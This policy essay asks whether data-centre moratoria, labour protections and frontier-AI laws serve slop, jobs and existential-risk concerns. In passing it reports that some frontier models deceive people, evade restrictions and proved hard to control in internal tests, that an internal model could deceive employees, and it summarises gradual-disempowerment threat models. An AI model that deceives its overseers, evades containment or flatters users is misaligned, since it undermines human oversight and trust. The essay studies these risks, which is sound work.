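In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded a non-profit to warn the public about AI, argues that a moratorium on data centres isn't enough. Krueger proposes that factories stop making chips that can train models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. This would prevent a stockpile of training chips from building up, and Krueger and colleagues estimate that governments could find and control more than 99.9 percent of the training chips that already exist.

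The proposal suits safety campaigners better than a data centre moratorium does, but it offers content and labour campaigners even less. A slop farm could still use a chip that runs an approved image generator. If factories switched to making such chips in bulk, running existing models might become cheaper.

### What a moratorium does to slop and jobs

A data centre moratorium would not switch off any model that people already use, but it could raise the price of using AI as demand grew and the supply of compute didn't.

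A higher price for AI would barely affect text slop. Suppose a content farm pays a tenth of a cent to generate an article and earns a fifth of a cent per view. If the price of AI doubles, the farm needs one view to cover the cost of the article instead of half a view. Its owner can also avoid data centres by running a downloaded model at home, which Schneier and Nathan Sanders say some people already do.

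Video takes much more compute, so a shortage might affect it more. A company such as the owner of Grok Imagine would have to choose between using its chips for free clips and using them for businesses that pay for coding agents, and it would probably limit the free clips first. Platform users might then see somewhat less video slop, though platforms could reduce it more reliably by no longer recommending it.

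The effect on jobs is similar. An employer who replaced a $40-an-hour worker with a system that costs $2 an hour will not rehire the worker if the price rises to $4. A higher price protects jobs only where AI costs nearly as much as the worker. Workers whose jobs AI can't yet do would benefit from any delay in more capable models. A national ban might give them a few extra months, and a state ban would give them a few hours.

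Construction workers would lose work during a moratorium, but the permanent job losses would be small. Data centres create about a hundredth as many jobs per unit of power as other industries, according to an electricity company's report cited in AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*.

### Water and electricity

Many people oppose data centres mainly because of the water and electricity they use, and some of the best-known claims about this are wrong. Masley cites a widely read story about a data centre that left nearby taps dry. The story was about damage during construction, but the headline suggested that the centre's normal operation had used up the water.

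The claim that each chatbot prompt uses a bottle of water is also far too high. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used about a quarter of a millilitre, so a half-litre bottle would cover around 2,000 prompts. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that all US data centres consumed about 66 billion litres for cooling in 2023, less than half of what the country's public water systems supply in one day. Both figures leave out water that power stations consume, and the industry has grown a lot since 2023. A large site can also strain a dry town's water supply, whatever the national total is. New York imposed its moratorium partly because officials still need to work out how to measure these local effects, according to Scientific American's *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*.

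The concern about electricity has a stronger basis. US data centres used about 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to TechBullion, or a little over 4 percent of the country's consumption. That is an average of 21 gigawatts. Common Dreams' *Pause data center buildout*, an opinion piece supporting a moratorium, cites a forecast that data centres drawing up to 100 gigawatts could open within ten years, and an estimate that about 37 percent of recently proposed gas-plant capacity is for data centres and AI. Growth on that scale would need expensive new power plants and lines, and a utility may spread the cost across all its customers.

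That doesn't mean data centres caused the increases so far. Electricity bills in Maine rose by roughly 60 percent between 2021 and 2026, and TechBullion cites this rise to explain the state's attempted moratorium. But the large data centres there were still only proposals, so they can't have caused much of it. Schneier and Nathan Sanders think the war with Iran has affected energy prices more visibly than AI has.

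Companies can resolve these complaints and still build, which is a problem for the safety campaigners. Hawley has co-sponsored a separate bill that would make data centres bring their own power source so that they don't raise other people's electricity bills. Microsoft has promised that its data centres won't raise electricity prices, although NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* notes that such promises are voluntary and that communities can't check them. Truth on the Market reports that Pennsylvania's governor has offered faster permits and tax incentives to developers who meet his standards. A developer there that addresses the neighbours' complaints could therefore finish its data centre sooner than if nobody had complained.

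### Does the bill build a coalition or a substitute?

The best case for the Sanders bill may be political and have little to do with compute. A reader who replied to Purser defended the bill as a way to introduce people who worry about jobs or the environment to the larger risks of AI. The reader thought these people might listen because the bill also takes their own concerns seriously, and compared it to the movement for more housing, which joins property developers, young renters and some socialists who can't stand each other.

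The bill would also put pressure on Congress. AI companies now gain from delay because they can build freely in the meantime. Under a moratorium, they would lose money every month until Congress passed the required laws, so their lobbyists would have a reason to help write those laws. But they would have an equally good reason to lobby for repeal, which would be much simpler than meeting conditions on issues as different as extinction and union apprenticeships. Purser thinks that tying so many problems together makes Congress less likely to solve any of them.

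Purser also worried that a bill from progressives could turn AI safety into a left-wing cause. Hawley's support for a moratorium in November suggests that opposition to data centres, at least, has not become one. Voters who dislike data centres may not want anything done about superintelligence, however. In a poll Masley discusses, people explained in their own words why they opposed data centres, and very few gave reasons related to AI safety. Krueger reads the midterms differently, citing other polls in which Americans favoured a pause in AI development itself.

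Masley fears that voters will mistake a moratorium for serious AI regulation. If one candidate wants strict rules for frontier models and another wants to ban data centres, the second may look tougher on AI companies. A politician who has passed a moratorium can claim to have dealt with AI, and the next person to propose testing frontier models will seem to be asking for an unnecessary second AI law. Schneier and Nathan Sanders suspect that AI companies are content with this, because they can withstand losing some building projects and would rather argue about those than about their power. One of their readers replied that people understand the problem perfectly well, but see data centres as "the only knob we have".

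The Sanders bill is less open to this criticism than the state moratoria, because it makes federal review of AI products a condition for resuming construction. Masley also makes an exception for a national moratorium with strict export controls, which might be part of good AI policy. New York's order includes neither product review nor export controls. Hochul could let it expire next summer with every data centre question settled and no new rules for the AI models that run in the centres.

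## Do job protections also reduce extreme risks?

One condition for ending the Sanders moratorium is that Congress prevent AI from displacing workers. Unions and lawmakers could try to prevent this, or at least soften its effects, through measures such as contracts, staffing rules, taxes and income support. Whether these measures would help the right people depends on whose work AI is taking, and the studies published in 2026 disagree about that.

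### What the employment studies found

The best-known study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses data from the US payroll company ADP to compare workers of the same age in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, while employment in the less exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent. If each group had started with 100 workers, the more exposed group would now have 89, which is 19 percent fewer than the other group's 110. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the full paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), which covers millions of workers, reports no sign of economy-wide job losses.

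The French results are similar for young people. In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues compared hiring on permanent contracts across occupations. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), the study covered more than 1,500 occupations, and hiring fell much more steeply in those highly exposed to AI. But fewer people also left their jobs, and firms that used AI intensively had about as many employees as other firms.

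Statistics Canada looked at labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians did fall, but it fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI.

| Country | Age | What changed after late 2022 | Jobs more exposed to AI | Jobs less exposed |
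|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22–25 | Number employed | −11% | +10% |
| France | 21–29 | Permanent hires | −28.3% | −7.5% |
| Canada | 15–29 | Hiring rate | −6% (from 3.2% to 3.0%) | −18% (from 4.0% to 3.3%) |

Tahsin Mehdi, an economist who worked on the Canadian study, said that US tariffs, changes in immigration and rapid population growth made it hard to isolate the effect of AI. Mehdi also warned against drawing strong conclusions from the weak market for programmers. Hiring rates in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5 to 1.9 percent, but they had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, and firms may have hired too many people. In Norway, about 35 percent of workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe, yet researchers there found no evidence that it had made young workers particularly vulnerable (Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young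 job seekers yet* (2026)).

The American gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or account for rising interest rates. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mostly assists workers, employment is flat or rising. However, the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They say their results are descriptive and cannot establish how much of the gap AI caused.

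AI is probably making it harder for young people to get a first job in some American and French occupations, but there is no sign yet of mass unemployment. Employers in both countries have mainly reduced hiring. This is a problem for job protections, because most of them cover people who already have a job.

### What the protections would slow

Workers have won their actual protections through union contracts. Besides the terms on replacement and rewriting, the Hollywood writers' 2023 agreement required studios to tell writers when they were given AI-generated material, and barred studios from forcing writers to use AI. Video-game performers won similar control over their digital replicas in 2025, after a strike of almost a year. They can also withdraw consent for new uses of their replicas during a strike, which prevents a company from replacing striking performers with digital copies of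 them.

Such contracts slow the use of AI in the workplaces they cover, but those workplaces are a small part of the economy. The actors' and writers' unions together have fewer than 200,000 members, roughly 0.1% of US workers. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to any union. Contracts also do little for graduates who can't get hired. None of these terms stops an AI company from training a stronger model, even if they bar studios from using it to write scripts.

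Rules requiring human staff can protect a whole occupation, including future workers. A 2025 Illinois law reserves therapy for licensed professionals and lets them use AI only in a supporting role. California's legislature twice passed bills requiring a human in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Understanding AI reports that union activists have had some success slowing the adoption of driverless vehicles in cities such as Boston.

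A staffing rule therefore slows deployment more reliably than a contract, but only in jobs that have little to do with extreme risk. A driverless truck may put a driver out of work, but it won't develop more advanced AI. A rule that kept human researchers in charge of AI development would be far more useful to safety campaigners. But AI researchers are well paid and few belong to a union, so the labour movement has little reason to ask for such a rule.

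Reporting requirements don't slow anything directly. In November 2025 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would make large companies tell the Labor Department each quarter how many jobs AI had led them to cut and how many positions it had led them to leave unfilled. The second number is more useful if AI mainly affects hiring, since a company can shrink its junior staff for years without laying anyone off.

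Employers would have to give the reason for their own job cuts, and they may not do so accurately. DG Trésor, the economic policy department of the French finance ministry, noted in 2026 that companies sometimes use AI as an excuse for redundancies with other causes. Other companies might prefer not to mention AI's role. In March 2025 New York added a question about automation to the form that employers file before mass layoffs, and in the first few months no employer answered yes.

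Even imperfect reports could help both groups. Unions would learn where to bargain, and safety campaigners would have an early measure of how quickly AI can do people's work. If the law also made AI developers report how much of their own research AI now does, it would give many safety campaigners the information they most want. That requirement would have to be added to the bill, though, and unions don't need it.

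### Taxes and income support

A tax on AI use could slow deployment if it were high enough. But an employer who can replace a $40-an-hour worker with a system that costs $2 an hour would save money at any tax below 1,900 percent. A lower tax might still protect some jobs that AI does noticeably worse than people.

People in the industry suggest much lower rates. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, floated a tax of perhaps 3 percent on AI companies' revenue from their models. A tax at that rate on Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would have raised about $489 million, or less than $2 for each American adult. Like a royalty for creators, it would raise some money for compensation without slowing AI much.

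Lawmakers could instead tax the compute used for training. Like a cap, this would target the development of stronger models, but developers could pay the tax and continue. It would not protect workers who compete with existing models.

Income support is not designed to slow AI. It ranges from temporary payments and retraining for people who lose their jobs to a universal basic income, paid to everyone whether or not they work. It can reach graduates who were never hired and have no employer to bargain with, but it is expensive. Paying $1,000 a month to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, around a hundred times Anthropic's annual revenue at its early 2026 rate. AI taxes could cover that only if AI companies grew enormously, which safety campaigners are trying to prevent.

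### Would lower profits reduce investment in frontier models?

Some safety campaigners may still support job protections because they think anything that makes automation less profitable will leave less money for frontier models. This applies scasper's argument for crude restrictions to labour law. The argument works only if a protection reduces what AI companies can sell, investors notice, and developers respond by cutting frontier research rather than something else.

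Current profits are a poor guide to whether this would work, because the industry plans to spend much more than it earns. In the forecast that MacCarthy and Klaus cite, infrastructure spending through 2030 is almost twice the related revenue. Investors are funding AI because they hope it will be far more profitable later, so losing a few customers today should matter less to them than losing the prospect of automating most work.

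Suppose a new frontier model will cost $10 billion and investors expect it to bring in $15 billion, of which $6 billion comes from replacing workers. If job protections eliminate a tenth of those replacement sales, the model still brings in $14.4 billion and the investors will surely fund it. If protections eliminate all of them, it brings in $9 billion, which is less than it cost. The investors would expect to lose money only if protections eliminated more than five-sixths of the replacement sales, although cautious investors would pull out sooner.

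The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a few contracts are unlikely to matter and why a credible ban on replacing workers throughout the economy might. Even under that ban, a studio could still buy AI tools for its writers, so developers would recover part of the lost revenue. Armies would keep buying AI, and if Scholl is right about how governments see it, public money might replace some of the private investment. AI companies could also keep using their own models for research, whatever the rules for other employers.

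Contracts that raise workers' pay make replacing them with AI more attractive to employers the contract doesn't bind, and to studios once their contracts expire. Safety campaigners who want to reduce investment in AI would do better to ask for limits on replacement than to support higher pay, though unions will want both.

### How people could lose control without a takeover

The strongest connection between jobs and existential risk, which has little to do with profits, comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes how humanity could lose control even if no AI ever plotted against it, whereas Häggström's argument was about a machine with dangerous goals that hides its intentions and then acts against people.

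1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly by deliberate means, such as voting, boycotts and strikes. They also do it without trying, because none of the systems can function without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work, people lose influence of both kinds. A strike achieves little when the employer has a machine that does the job, and people without wages have less money with which to tell businesses what to make.
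4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying for laws that let them replace more.
6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence decisions, and they may not even be able to secure food and shelter.

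Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the second step with coffee. People in rich countries can reliably buy a cup because farmers, shippers and baristas want their money, and these buyers have money mainly because they do useful work. None of the suppliers has to care about them. If the buyers' work stopped being useful, they couldn't get coffee unless somebody else decided to give them an income.

This outcome can happen even if nobody wants it. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision may lose to a faster rival that doesn't, so each company gives AI more authority. Companies and workers may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to have soon. This could start with a fall in the hiring of young people, though the Canadian figures show that hiring also falls for ordinary reasons.

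The paper distinguishes two possible results. In the milder one, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, while machines make a growing share of economic decisions and most activity comes to have little to do with what people want. In the more extreme one, AI outbids people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. The researchers count even the milder result as an enormous loss, because people could no longer choose their own future.

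### Why some safety researchers are unconvinced

*Gradual Disempowerment* has critics who take existential risk seriously. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the economic step in its argument is unconvincing because people get income from property as well as from work. If wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of land, companies and machines, who would still be human. Governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. Some people would lose influence, but this would leave a small number of people with extreme power rather than disempower everyone.

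This distinction matters much more to safety campaigners than to unions. If a few executives and officials stay in control, they can at least keep humanity alive, and they may share the proceeds. But a truck driver who owns no shares loses both wages and bargaining power whether an AI or a billionaire ends up in charge. The objection therefore weakens the case that job losses lead to extinction but barely affects labour's complaint. It also brings that complaint closer to McCoy's, which was always about unaccountable power.

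*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions how the powerful few could lose control if AI did what they wanted. Presidents and chief executives could ask a truthful AI whether they were heading for disaster, and they are few enough to agree on how to stop. The essay offers a rough personal guess that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. It finds the danger more plausible if AI is slightly misaligned. In its example, about 20 frontier companies sell AI that flatters its users and plays down long-term risks, and people come to see it as normal for AI to use resources for its own purposes.

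Solving alignment might not be enough to protect workers, though people who think it is solvable may doubt that anything else is needed. In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one participant said the current technical plans are necessary but insufficient because nobody knows what to do once they succeed. Another disagreed, saying that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off, is suited to exactly this problem. But a corrigible system would help the person who controls it, and would help a dismissed worker only if that person wanted it to.

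Another objection is that a slow problem doesn't have to be solved now, because in ten years people will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. Kulveit and colleagues expect responding to get harder with time, because people would be losing the means to do it. Their argument seems more convincing for workers than for governments. A government can pass a law at any time, but a union can win a strike only while the employer still needs its members. The Hollywood strikes of 2023 worked because the studios could not yet make films without writers and actors.

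The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises several accounts of gradual disempowerment and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If a pause or a technical obstacle stopped AI from replacing most work, the later steps would not follow.

### Which protections would preserve human influence?

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats job loss as a step towards a gradual loss of control, and suggests managing how AI enters society and making sure people's basic needs are met. Income support would help meet those needs and prevent the worst outcome for as long as it lasted. But if Kulveit and colleagues are even partly right, it wouldn't restore the influence people had through their work, and a government funded by taxes on AI would depend less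 on its citizens.

Oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison. Several Gulf monarchies pay for generous public services with oil money but give citizens little say in government. Norway also has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, but its democratic institutions were strong before it found any. So a basic income paid for by AI need not end democracy, but it would be safer to introduce it while governments still depend on people's work.

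Staffing rules do more to keep people involved, but they may preserve less influence than they seem to. If only dockworkers can run the cranes, a strike stops the port. If AI can run the cranes and the law merely requires a person to sit beside them, a strike stops the port only until the government suspends the law. The workers' power then depends on their political influence, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to decline. A country with strict staffing rules might also lose business to countries without them.

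Some jobs give people influence that doesn't depend on how efficiently they work. A judge can refuse to approve an unlawful search, and an officer can refuse to fire on a crowd. Requiring humans in such positions would preserve a check on power even when machines could do the work faster. Public employees' unions would have reason to support the requirement because it would protect their members' jobs, and safety campaigners would have reason to support it even if they didn't care about the jobs. But it would protect far fewer jobs than labour wants, since most people do work like processing invoices or making deliveries.

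### When compensation ends the dispute

Labour and safety campaigners are most likely to split when employers or governments offer money. Dockworkers on the US West Coast accepted such an offer in 1960, when their union agreed to let employers mechanise the ports in return for a promised $29 million over about five years for early retirement and guaranteed wages. The union's members got security and a share of the gains, and container shipping expanded with their consent.

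A similar bargain over AI might be good for workers, but it would remove their main reason to oppose stronger models. If Congress guaranteed anyone displaced by AI 80 percent of their former pay for five years, many people would reasonably stop campaigning. The next training run would still go ahead on schedule, perhaps with less public opposition, and any chance of it producing an AI that nobody could control would be unchanged. If the payments came from a share of AI revenue, the recipients would also lose money during a pause in AI development, as creators with royalties would.

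Congress could avoid that conflict by funding the support from general taxes, so that a pause would not reduce anyone's benefit, but this wouldn't give recipients a reason to want one. The labour movement may also be harder to satisfy with money than the example suggests, because its complaints, in Merchant's account, included surveillance and worse working conditions as well as lost jobs. Benefits would not give workers a say over which machines their employer installs. Safety campaigners have more to gain from supporting that demand than from supporting compensation, though a say over the machines in a warehouse would fall far short of a say over what Anthropic or OpenAI trains next.

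## Do rules for the most powerful models reduce low-quality content or protect jobs?

Safety campaigners want the law to influence what Anthropic or OpenAI trains next. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on the most powerful models, and a bill in Congress would go much further. Lawmakers didn't write these measures mainly to reduce slop or protect jobs, but the measures could still help with either.

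### What the frontier laws require

All three laws use training compute to decide which models are powerful enough to regulate.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
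| New York's RAISE Act | Roughly the same large developers | Publish and follow a safety plan; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, duties for models with "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, unless they show that a model poses no such risk | Test models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft | Duties began in August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

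European regulators have begun to use their powers, sending formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to the trade site Forkast. The two state laws are less secure because the federal government could still stop states from enforcing them, which is called federal preemption.

SB 53 requires developers to plan for catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime largely by itself, or evades control. If AI cost illustrators and composers billions in income, the loss would not count, because it would build up over years and income is not property.

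The European definition is broader and includes harm to "society as a whole". But the voluntary code that most large developers follow focuses on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Large-scale manipulation could cover a disinformation campaign, but not mass-produced fake recipes.

A less demanding set of European duties helps artists more. These duties apply to general-purpose models whether or not they pose a systemic risk. Developers must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs. The European Commission uses 10^23 training operations as a rough guide to which models are covered, a thousandth of the American threshold.

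### Why compute thresholds miss most slop

A useful content tool can be trained with far less computation than the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Training Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from 2022 that anyone can download, took 150,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, according to its developers. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion of the relevant operations per second, so the training used no more than about 1.7 × 10^23 operations. The threshold is about 590 times that maximum. Chips rarely run at full speed, and at a more realistic 35 percent the ratio would be about 1,700.

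A text farm can also use a model far below the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B can run on a good home computer and write a passable recipe. It has 8 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on about 15 trillion word fragments. Training a language model takes about six operations per adjustable number for each fragment, so this one took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, or about one 140th of the threshold.

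Lawmakers could lower the threshold to cover both models, but they would then be asking universities and small companies for plans to prevent mass deaths from models that can barely write a working program. Content farms would also still have the copies they already hold.

Some slop comes from companies above the threshold. The owner of Grok Imagine can publish a safety plan, report every incident, keep its weights secure and still generate billions of videos a year. A frontier law would reduce that number only if it covered what the company does with ordinary output, or if compliance were so expensive that the company closed the service. Publishing a plan and reporting incidents cost very little compared with training the model.

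Compute thresholds also have problems as safety rules. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht points out that the policies needed to reduce the risk keep changing, for example as developers gain more from later stages of training or from giving a model more compute while it answers. Leicht thinks a movement that had committed to a threshold of 10^25 operations would now have an unworkable demand. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives the small model some of the same abilities with much less compute.

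Legislators can provide for changes to a law's definitions. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates every year. A federal bill that Senator Hawley introduced in 2025 sets an initial threshold of 10^26 operations but would let Congress approve a different definition proposed by the energy secretary, according to Congress Docket.

### Would a ban on superintelligence reach today's AI?

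A narrow ban on superintelligence, like the one a widely signed public statement called for in 2025, would leave every current tool in use, so it would not affect content farms. It would do more for workers, because a superintelligence could do nearly any office job and the ban would keep it off the market. But employers can automate a great deal of work without superintelligence, for example by using one system to replace a bookkeeper and another to replace a translator.

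The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is much broader. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced systems, which the sponsors' summary defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had written clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, and their systems would need federal approval before deployment. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

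The bill's definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed as the bill developed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, included any system that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that the best models of late 2026 already meet that definition. According to Stan, the bill now covers systems that beat people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It is harder to argue that today's models meet this newer definition.

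The bill's ban on "precursor" traits is more likely to reach them. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. Reason argues that this would outlaw frontier models that people already use. The known traits allow a fairly good test of that claim:

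- **Automating or greatly accelerating AI research.** The sponsors' own press release said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's help with research.
- **Getting around restrictions to hack into computers.** The sponsors said that current models can do this too.
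- **Deceiving people.** Researchers already use AI agents to correct deception in other models, so some models evidently have this trait.
- **Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.** Anthropic put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would give significant help of this kind.
- **Modifying its own functions.** This depends on what counts as a function. A coding agent that rewrites its own instructions might qualify, or the trait might require a model to change its own weights.

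Since one trait is enough, the critics are right about the ordinary meaning of these words. A court might still read them more narrowly, for example by deciding that a system "automates" AI research only if it does the whole job without people. US courts usually interpret an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. But few companies would want to rely on a narrow reading, because the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, as Reason points out.

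Casar, who hopes AI will bring medical breakthroughs, has said that the bill would not pause all AI (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). His claim is true of the pause, which depends on training compute. The precursor ban is separate, and the wording Reason quotes has no minimum size.

As critics read it, the bill would protect more jobs than anything unions have won so far. A company that replaced half its programmers with a frontier model would have to stop using the model and might need to hire some of them back. Platform users would gain less, because the bill may not cover image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion can't do AI research or hack into a computer, and although people use its pictures to deceive others, it's doubtful that this counts as deception by the model. Unlike most rules for developers, a ban on possession could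 in theory reach models that people have already downloaded, but the police would have to find the copies.

The sponsors could answer the critics by rewriting the list to clearly exclude current models. Safety campaigners would lose little if the new wording still stopped the next generation, but the change would remove most of the protection for workers who compete with today's models. Those workers may never have heard that the bill offered it.

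People who take existential risk seriously disagree about the bill. The Associated Press reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). They included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the current path. Roll Call reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) supported a new agency and was open to a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but opposed a permanent ban by one country alone.

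ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, rejected the whole idea because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower families' costs. This objection is stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause, which would delay a new drug but not prevent it. The delay would still harm patients who need the drug this year.

The precursor list has a good rationale. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* argues that a law defined by catastrophic results would act too late, and that lawmakers should ban specific, measurable steps towards the danger, as nuclear treaties do. The Sanders and Casar bill intervenes early, but its terms "could lead to" and "greatly accelerate" are not measurable. A limit on how much of its research a developer may leave to AI without human approval would be easier to check, though companies would argue over how to count it.

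Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. The larger bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it. A skinny bill would need a definition that makes clear whether it covers a model that writes half of its successor's training code. Under a narrow definition, every current product could stay on sale, so the bill would do nothing for platform users. Workers would benefit later if the bill slowed progress towards systems able to replace them.

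The larger bill had no co-sponsors when Forkast described it as more of a "legislative marker" than a near-term threat to companies. The Democrats' midterm victories may have improved its chances, but Trump could veto it. He told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that lawmakers are also pursuing a ban in Britain.

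### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

AI companies could also decline to release their strongest models. Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Many of the staff no longer believed the strongest existing models were safe to release, and some of those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

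If a company keeps a model to itself, no outsider can use it to plan an attack, and no other employer can buy it to replace staff. But the protection for jobs may not last. A company that won't sell its excellent AI accountant could use it to offer accounting services itself. Accountants at other firms would then lose their jobs because their employers lost customers, even though those employers had bought no AI.

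Slop would hardly change, and companies might even promote their older models harder to make up for the lost sales.

The main problem for existential risk is that a model can be dangerous even if it has no customers. Inside the company, it works close to the chips, the research code and perhaps its own weights. It can try to persuade or deceive the employees who use it, and it can help build its successor. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

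Leicht also objects on political grounds that a movement could celebrate internal-only models as a victory when they are counterproductive. The public would see less of what AI can do, which was also Masley's worry about a shortage of data centres, and a few executives would have abilities that nobody else could match or examine. That is a poor result for anyone who shares McCoy's worry about unaccountable power.

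Withholding a model is also different from slowing development. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, describes two ways for one company to show real restraint. It can use a lead over its rivals to do safety work, or it can drop out of the race. Both require the company to stop or slow its development of stronger models, at least for a while. But a three-month lead gives a company only three months for safety work, and if it drops out, the remaining companies can carry on. Carlsmith therefore thinks governments should ban dangerous development until a neutral third party has certified that it meets clear safety standards.

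SB 53 partly covers internal use by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban internal as well as external deployment of a system with a precursor trait, so a company couldn't comply just by cancelling a release.

### Rules that could serve both aims

Carlsmith guesses that counting other dangers, such as mass unemployment, would generally strengthen the case for restraining AI. But a rule written for catastrophes won't necessarily help with those dangers. Some more ordinary regulatory tools could address both catastrophes and other dangers, but lawmakers would have to extend each one deliberately.

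Incident reporting already comes closest to covering both sets of concerns. Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists "healthy labor and other markets" alongside public safety among what advanced AI puts at risk. Its reportable incidents include loss of control, scheming by a model and "significant erosion of civil liberties or markets", according to Congress Docket. Senator Marsha Blackburn put a similar evaluation programme in a package that also included rules to protect children online, according to her office.

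Unlike a model's escape, though, job losses and slop rarely happen as distinct incidents. A company may stop hiring graduates over three years, and one fake recipe is too minor to report. The law would need to require regular statistics on these harms. The company behind a video generator could report how many clips the tool made each month, and a platform could report how many AI clips it recommended and paid for. For jobs, Blackburn's later proposal, the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, includes quarterly reports much like those in the Warner and Hawley bill.

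**Outside audits** could replace some of this self-reporting. They can produce findings like METR's estimate of how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, which is useful to unions as well as safety campaigners because the same models will soon be doing other people's work. But an auditor looking for dangerous abilities has no reason to count spam, so to help content campaigners, the audit would have to cover training data, how well the developer's watermarks survive editing, and what accounts making thousands of items a day do with them. According to the law firm Steptoe (2026), a federal bill from Representative Madeleine Dean and Senator Peter Welch would give copyright owners the more limited power to use a subpoena to find out whether a developer trained on their work.

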